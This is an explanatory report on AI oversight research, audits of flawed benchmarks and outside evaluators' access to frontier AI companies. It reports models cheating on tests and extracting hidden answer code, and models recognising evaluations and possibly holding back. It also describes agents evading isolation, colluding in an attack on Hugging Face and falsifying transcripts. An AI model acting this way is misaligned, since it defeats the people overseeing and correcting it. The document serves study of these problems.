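| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden function in a program | Both sides improved, judges more slowly | 10.0% |
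| Wargames | Keep an AI under control in a simulated company | Judges improved, the other side did not | 9.4% |

The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. A favourable trend is also not enough, since judges gained more from ability in Wargames than in the other games but still had the lowest chance of success. They would have needed a better starting position or a much larger increase in ability.

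The chances generally fell further as the gap widened. The best number of steps rose with the gap in every game except Backdoor Code, where two steps were best for a middle range of gaps and one step was best for larger ones.

None of these figures is close to the standards for other dangerous technologies. American regulators, for example, want the yearly chance of core damage at a nuclear reactor to stay below 1 in 10,000. Developers would also have to repeat the process for later systems. Even if each attempt had a 10% chance of failing, it would be more likely than not that at least one had failed by the seventh.

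### How far to trust the estimates

The 400-point results extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models' general ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap between any two was 274 points. The calculation assumes that skill keeps rising in a straight line beyond that range, although the theory predicts that it will eventually level off.

Those general ratings come from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' replies and vote for the one they prefer. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of ability. A model can win votes by being pleasant or persuasive without being right, as the experiments on human feedback showed. A 400-point gap in ratings may therefore reflect a smaller or larger gap in the skills that matter for oversight.

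The strongest model in the study was an early 2025 version of GPT-4o, far behind the systems on sale by late 2026. Newer models might have moved both lines. The debate experiments used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability, so the encouraging trend for debate may depend on the choice of questions.

Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If they share weaknesses, their failures would tend to occur together, and the whole chain would succeed more often than the product suggests. But a system could also pass one step with a flaw that makes it a worse judge than its rating suggests, which would lower the chance of success at the next step. Engels and colleagues measured only single steps, so we can't tell from their data which effect is stronger.

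The researchers also told the models to act as adversaries. A system that had learned to deceive during training might be better at it than one following instructions, and many systems might not try at all. The figures therefore estimate how often oversight would work against a system that is trying to defeat it. Engels and colleagues hope that more realistic versions of their games could be used to estimate the chance of humans losing control of AI, but that would also require estimating how likely a system is to try to defeat oversight.

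### Judging the judges' criticisms

People can also add levels by asking judges to review one another's reviews, without making the judges more able. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggested that reviewing might be easier at each level than at the one below. Checking a long proof is hard, for instance, but someone who reads two criticisms of it knows which steps to examine.

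One study tested nested critique with 32 university graduates. Some answered questions, some read two answers and wrote a critique with their own verdict, and others reviewed two critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for the first answers to 83% for critiques, 91% for critiques of critiques and 94% after one more level.

Much of that gain came from extra work. A top-level verdict took about as much effort as seven first answers, and a majority vote among seven such answers would have scored 86%. A vote among critiques of critiques, at the same total effort, scored 91%. The top level beat that vote by less than two questions out of 64.

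The last level was less useful when the same people judged AI models that were better at the tasks than they were. People did better with critiques than alone, but they did worse at the third level of criticism than at the second in three of four tests, and better in the fourth. These differences ranged from one to five questions out of 64, so the tests can't establish the best number of levels. Wen and Lou's team left that question open.

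AI models mostly gained little from reviewing their own work in this way. When one model critiqued two wrong answers to hard questions, it reached the right answer only 1.1% of the time. When it received one right and one wrong answer, it succeeded 55.5% of the time, not much better than choosing at random. Extra levels of review can do little to correct errors that the first answers share.

Checks can also be added without adding levels. In the protocol of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), people accept a model's claim only if it passes a set of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If the checks are independent, each additional one makes a false claim less likely to get through, as with several introducers in PGP. In nested oversight, by contrast, each added level is another game the judges have to win.

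### Oversight with a target error rate

A developer might prefer a single layer of weak judges with a known error rate to a tall chain with an uncertain one. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, designed such a method for AI agents that take many actions in a row:

1. A strong agent proposes several actions and scores how useful each would be. One option is always a cautious fallback, such as doing nothing.
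2. Weaker overseers score the same actions. The more their scores for an action differ from their scores for the fallback, the larger its penalty.
3. The method multiplies each penalty by a caution level, subtracts the result from the agent's score and selects the action with the highest total.
4. After each action, the caution level rises if the action caused harm and falls slightly if it did not.

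Suppose the target is harm in at most 5% of actions. Each harmful action raises the caution level by 0.95 units, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05, so 19 harmless actions cancel one harmful action. If more than 5% of actions are harmful, caution keeps rising until the agent has to use the fallback. Overman and Bayati proved that the long-run rate of harm stays within the target even if an adversary chooses the situations. Poor overseers mainly make the agent less useful, provided they notice some difference between a harmful action and the fallback.

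In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was acting against its users. In a set of text-based games, the method greatly reduced unethical actions with little loss of reward for the agent. The rate of violations was close to the target in both tests.

The guarantee requires a safe fallback and someone who can tell afterwards whether an action did harm. Many effects of a superhuman system's work might be too slow or subtle for anyone to recognise, and unrecognised harm does not raise the caution level. The guarantee also covers only the average over many actions, so a 5% limit may be acceptable for faulty code that a programmer can repair, but not for an action that could cause a disaster the first time.

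## What audits of AI tests have found

A target error rate is useful only if someone counts the errors correctly. Evaluators usually count an AI model's errors with a test suite, or benchmark, so they have to trust the people who wrote its tasks and marking rules. In 2026 several teams checked that work and found serious faults in well-known benchmarks.

### Coding tests that fail correct programs

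SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model reads a description of a fault in a public project and changes the code, which must then pass hidden tests taken from the original human repair. Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

Many faults remained after the review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4% of these tasks had faults that made them extremely hard or impossible. In one, the hidden tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct program that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered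 one bug, but the tests checked fixes for three.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%. They could score higher by recalling answers from their training data, a problem known as contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could recite details of some tasks or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Above 84%, a higher score might therefore mean that a model has memorized more answers.

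OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated these by running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions, counting 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the set). Engineers reviewed the same tasks, five to each, and counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. OpenAI's figure also includes tasks whose tests were lax enough to let incomplete repairs pass.

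The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of these passes could be due to lax tests and others to copying. The ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

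### Wrong answers in mathematics and science

FrontierMath consists of original problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it, had mathematicians review every problem. Second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. Epoch AI's later *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate.

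Both figures were far too low. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the problems thoroughly, and in June Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12, a total of 42% of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

Mathematicians who read an official solution may repeat its author's mistake. A model that solves the problem another way gets a different answer, so people know which problem to check. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that Epoch had already found two faulty problems this way while testing GPT-5.2 Pro.

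Disagreement with the answer key becomes a better sign of a faulty key as models improve. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's answers are wrong, and set aside the few questions that both the key and the model get wrong. If a model is right 70% of the time, the share of its apparent failures that are really the key's fault is:

(0.70 × 0.05) / (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 11%

On the same benchmark, 84% of the mistakes attributed to a model that is right 99% of the time are errors in the benchmark itself.

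Physicists reviewed 250 benchmark answers that models had supposedly got wrong and found only 12 genuine errors in physics, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*. The preprint, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's average on one set of expert-written questions rose from 47% to 79% after the corrections. Part of the rise comes from dropping faulty questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. The corrected scores may also be somewhat too high, because the physicists rechecked only the answers marked wrong and would have missed wrong answers that a grader had accepted.

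The newest audit covers MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark of school and university subjects. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave twelve models 5,406 MMLU questions. Of the 69 disputed questions, 63 had wrong answers in the key, and the models' shared answer was right in 61 cases. The key may contain more wrong answers, because a question would not have been disputed if the models made the same mistake as the key.

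### Two scores for one model

A benchmark can give the same model very different scores even when the benchmark's answers are all correct. In September 2026, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two results on the same day for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. The model scored 62.7% with one harness (the software through which a model takes a test) and 99.9% with another.

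ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best score in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

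OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the model could keep its reasoning and condense its history, as it does in OpenAI's products. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare companies fairly, and it thinks a truly general AI should manage with one. Scores with a product's own settings are more useful to someone who plans to use the model, but Standard scores are better for comparing companies' models because each company's adapter adds its own engineering.

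News stories often compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison was with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which was still a large improvement.

The software environment used for a test can change which model ranks first. On ShellBench, a test of everyday office and personal tasks, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment and lost to it in another, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. But when METR ran three models on its new task suite in both its old and new testing software, their results barely changed.

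### Too few long tasks

METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they take people. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and times them. For each model, METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

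METR's time-horizon curve is poorly supported for long tasks because there are few of them. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, so one broken task would spoil a fifth of the evidence at that length. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026.

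In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans changed the estimated speed of progress by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's chart is therefore better evidence that models are improving quickly than that a particular model can do ten-hour tasks.

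Many users would also want to know the length of tasks a model can complete 99% of the time. METR does not report this, partly because measuring it would require many more tasks and partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The longer tasks are slow to prepare because someone has to be timed doing them, which can take a month for a single task.

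Even a very hard test may not stay hard for long. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network and expected no model released in 2026 to break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A perfect record establishes a minimum for the model's ability but not a maximum.

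### Three readings for a model that cheats

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. METR found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

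METR's estimate of the model's ability depended almost entirely on how it treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated left METR without data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

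METR considered none of the three figures from its own test robust, so it relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the company it was evaluating. From these it concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research.

Some AI models cheat on tests much more often than others. On CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Claude Opus 5.5 had an 11% probability of cheating and Grok had 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. These rates may also depend on the set-up. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and one of CheatBench's creators said telling a model to do its own work sometimes helps.

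### Models that recognise tests

Cheating leaves traces that reviewers can find, but a model that recognises a test could behave better than it would with ordinary users, or hide an ability, and its answers might look normal. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. According to thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had.

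Evaluators can count only the visible signs that a model recognises a test, and thezvi maintains that GPT-6 Astra could already recognise tests without saying so. He also worried that GPT-6.2 Astra might have held back on biology tests, where some scores fell slightly, but his worry was general and he offered no direct evidence. The published findings show that models recognise some tests, but not how much this changes their scores.

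METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse misbehaviour. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would have to consider that it might have learned to avoid detection. Another test of the same kind would not settle whether the model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

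A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviewed about 100 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and identified poor construct validity, misaligned incentives and gaming of results as systemic problems.

TecnoAndroid's *Benchmark IA sotto accusa* reports that Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford give BBQ, a test for social bias, as an example. In one question, John and Mary are going to the gym, and the model has to say who is stronger. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. The score partly measures reading comprehension and skill at spotting traps, because a biased model that spots the trap will pass and an unbiased model that misreads the question may fail.

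Koyejo and Truong's group examined 56 benchmarks with methods from psychological testing and found that the benchmarks' results contradicted one another. Two tests of the same quality should rank models similarly, and tests of different qualities should not just produce the same rankings. Evaluators can check this without knowing whether any single answer is right, but agreement between two tests is weak evidence if models can score well on both with the same trick.

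Automatic marking also favours tasks with clear answers. Citing data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks therefore greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. METR's own research partly supports him, since models did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole. Naam's argument is compatible with the physics audit, because a model can be better than its score suggests at well-defined problems but worse at everything else.

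### Errors in questions that no human can answer

In the FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro audits, AI models flagged possible errors and people confirmed them. People can sometimes confirm an error in a problem they couldn't solve themselves. For example, a programmer who couldn't repair a piece of software can still see that a hidden test requires a function name missing from the description. But if a model flags the official answer to a research problem as wrong because of a subtle step that no mathematician can judge, people can't tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

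If no human can solve a test problem, auditors could compare the answer key with answers from several other models, and would probably catch many errors. But the key was likely written by another AI system, and the auditors would miss any errors it shares with those models. Changing the key to match most of the models' answers would make the benchmark look more accurate, but could remove right answers.

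Evaluators can avoid answer keys by choosing tasks where success is easy to see, such as breaking into a simulated network. They can also have a computer check formal proofs, but the formal statement of the problem must still be correct. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 open problems. AI wrote 18 of the formal statements, and Epoch warned that they might contain errors.

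AI models are not yet good at designing tests of AI. For METR's November update, models proposed new evaluations, but according to Newsroom America, METR's researchers considered none of them useful.

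## How outside evaluators assess frontier AI companies

People still have to decide what to test in a frontier model, and outsiders need the developer's permission to test much of it. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. These tests can show what a model does, but not how the company trained it or what problems its staff had already noticed.

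In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then pledged to give such evaluators, known as embedded evaluators, "employee-like access". By December both companies had signed agreements with quite different terms.

### METR, SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic

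Six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team may not share what it learns with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

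Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in a few categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions |
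| Third | Much like an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, because Anthropic could have stopped SecureBio from publishing an unfavourable one.

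Evaluators also differ in how they are funded. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, although it accepts free access to companies' models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if it reports unfavourably.

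Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he says that banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of experience with them, whereas six people will spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents. Another difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners.

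### What a redacted report leaves readers to trust

A METR report of 5 November shows how much a redaction can matter even when the company has no veto. In a project that began before the embedding agreement, METR studied whether Anthropic was developing AI faster than before. Using about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that much of the increase came from AI helping with the research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

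Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too.

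His second reason is a good one if the speedup is dangerous. But it means that readers learn METR's conclusion without most of the evidence, so other experts can't check the analysis for mistakes. METR did disclose that its own team was uncertain and partly disagreed, so readers can at least see how confident the people who inspected the evidence were.

Anthropic also has its own index of how much of its AI research is automated, with Claude models as the raters. If Claude tends to overrate AI's contribution, the index will be too high. Its trend could also change just because Anthropic switched to a newer model as the rater. METR's estimate is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on Claude's ratings of its own contribution, though it depends on data Anthropic supplied.

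### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In its announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said it would give the four evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers.

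| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff the team can question |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of its kind; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, has only preliminary agreement | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
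| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has published the most detailed terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

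The rule about conversations with staff is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it and Apollo can't establish it otherwise, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the employee said.

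Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI. The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several AI developers might be worth more in the long run. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*. Goodfire sells its technology to AI developers, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with them. It may still find real faults, and its refusal to be bought is some evidence that it values its independence.

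### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many AI safety researchers said the agreements fell far short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*) that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee outside the approved group contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which makes it hard for the employee to report a problem confidentially.

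OpenAI had also just fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed their account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the dismissals might discourage other employees from talking to evaluators. Korbak later called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

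OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said evaluators were getting deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims they are checking.

Ahmad's defence is reasonable when the question is narrow. An evaluator who wants to know whether a monitor catches a particular kind of misbehaviour needs the monitor and some test cases, and may have little use for Slack. But Altman promised more, and narrow access is a poor way to find problems that neither side thought to ask about. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but concludes that they break Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI linked them to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House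 and did not mention the promise.

### How the terms compare with evaluators' own demands

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, lists five conditions for a credible evaluation. Evaluators should be independent and open about their methods, access and findings. Companies should use several evaluators with different expertise, give them the access of a highly privileged employee, and be unable to retaliate against them.

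METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close to meeting the letter's conditions on access and publication, except for the model architecture. Accenture's arrangement does not meet the condition on independence, which rules out other significant business with the company. SecureBio's does not meet the condition on openness as long as Anthropic has to approve what it publishes. OpenAI uses several evaluators with different skills, but its terms fall well short of the access the letter asks for, which includes direct, one-on-one conversations with relevant staff.

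Some signatories lead organisations that would benefit from the funding and access they ask for, but they have limited power to insist on either. Jacob Steinhardt, the head of Transluce, signed the letter in September, and in November Transluce accepted an agreement that lets OpenAI approve which researchers Transluce can speak to. An evaluator that refuses poor terms learns nothing about the model, so it may sensibly accept them and disclose how they limited the evaluation.

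*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers another scale, with four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of an AI system, and the highest is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive its auditors. OpenAI's agreements are nearer the bottom, since they cover selected questions. METR can examine Anthropic more broadly, but it still depends on Anthropic's systems and records being genuine, so it is far from the top.

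### The METR and Redwood investigation

Embedded evaluators had published little by December, so the best record of what outsiders can do inside a company is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

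OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered. It agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's systems, whether the incident was part of a pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators took no payment. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

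The evaluators originally had two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and they substantially revised their report after each return. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main communication channel. The later set was better evidence because OpenAI had less discretion over its contents.

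The investigators also tested whether the set was complete. They picked 100 messages between agents at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages. They still relied on OpenAI for the archive of messages, and they could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use that model either.

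Agents had also falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious cases, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

### AI agents as investigators

The investigators could not have read the evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). If each transcript held a million words, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 3,600 working days:

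1,300 × 1,000,000 / (250 × 60 × 8 × 3) = 3,611

They therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. OpenAI supplied the computing power, worth roughly $400,000. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators checked samples where they could. Wijk and colleagues report that they "heavily delegated" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", and give three reasons to be cautious about the results.

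The agents made errors and poor judgments that the investigators did not notice for some time, so others probably remain undetected. Wijk and colleagues believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors they found.

Second, GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which may have made that agent's behaviour look more innocent or more impressive than it was. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an action was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it made the error worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem. This was probably because both agents had the same bias.

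Third, the analysis agents might have lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the investigators were using a model to examine evidence about its own behavior. The investigators saw no sign of lying but were not confident that they would have caught it.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were studying, so the analysis agents had no advantage in ability to make up for their bias. His main conclusion was that people lack good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents are doing.

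The report's message count is less uncertain than its account of why the agents acted as they did. A simple text search can count messages with little need for an AI's judgment, while the account depends much more on how GPT-5.6 Sol selected and summarised the agents' reasoning. Investigators could test this kind of analysis in future by having another company's model analyse the same transcripts, or by hiding known misbehaviour in some of them and counting how much the analysis agents find.

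Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, concluded that the investigation was "not exactly a complete study". That is true, but the investigators themselves disclosed most of its faults. Without their work, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which the investigators did not see before its release and did not try to verify.

### Who approves the evaluators

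Both companies choose their own evaluators. As of December 2026, a reader who doubts an evaluator will mostly find that nobody else has approved it. The White House accord of September encourages companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, but it is voluntary. California passed laws in 2026 on bodies that verify AI systems and on a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help people learn who carried out an audit, but being listed is little evidence of an auditor's skill unless someone tests the applicants.

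Governments can also investigate companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has opened an inquiry into AI developers. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". Courts and regulators can demand documents that a company would rather withhold, whereas embedded evaluators have to rely on an agreement with the company. But legal inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong.

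Officials may also depend on the same evaluators as the companies do. METR works with the UK's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European Union's AI Office. This probably makes those bodies more competent, but someone who asks them for a second opinion on METR's work may get an opinion that METR partly shaped.

### Whether licensed auditors would repeat the rating agencies' failure

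A government could go further and license AI auditors. The case against this is that American regulators did something similar with credit rating agencies before 2008, and the agencies inflated their ratings. If the law required or rewarded a licensed auditor's approval, companies would want it whether or not anyone believed it, and would have a reason to hire the most lenient auditor. A regulator might also hesitate to withdraw a licence, because few organisations can audit a frontier model.

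Supporters can reply that these problems came from letting issuers choose and pay their judges, which AI companies can already do without any licences. A regulator that licenses auditors can change those terms. Suppose there are five licensed auditors, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain dangerous model. If the company can try all five and publish only a favourable verdict, the chance that it gets an approval is:

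1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

If the regulator assigns one auditor at random, the chance is 10%. The regulator could pay the auditor from a levy on all AI companies, so that the auditor would not lose its income for giving a strict verdict. Auditors could also examine models and training records themselves, whereas the rating agencies usually did not check the loans. The Forum's letter supports enforceable conditions like these, including a ban on payment that depends on the findings.

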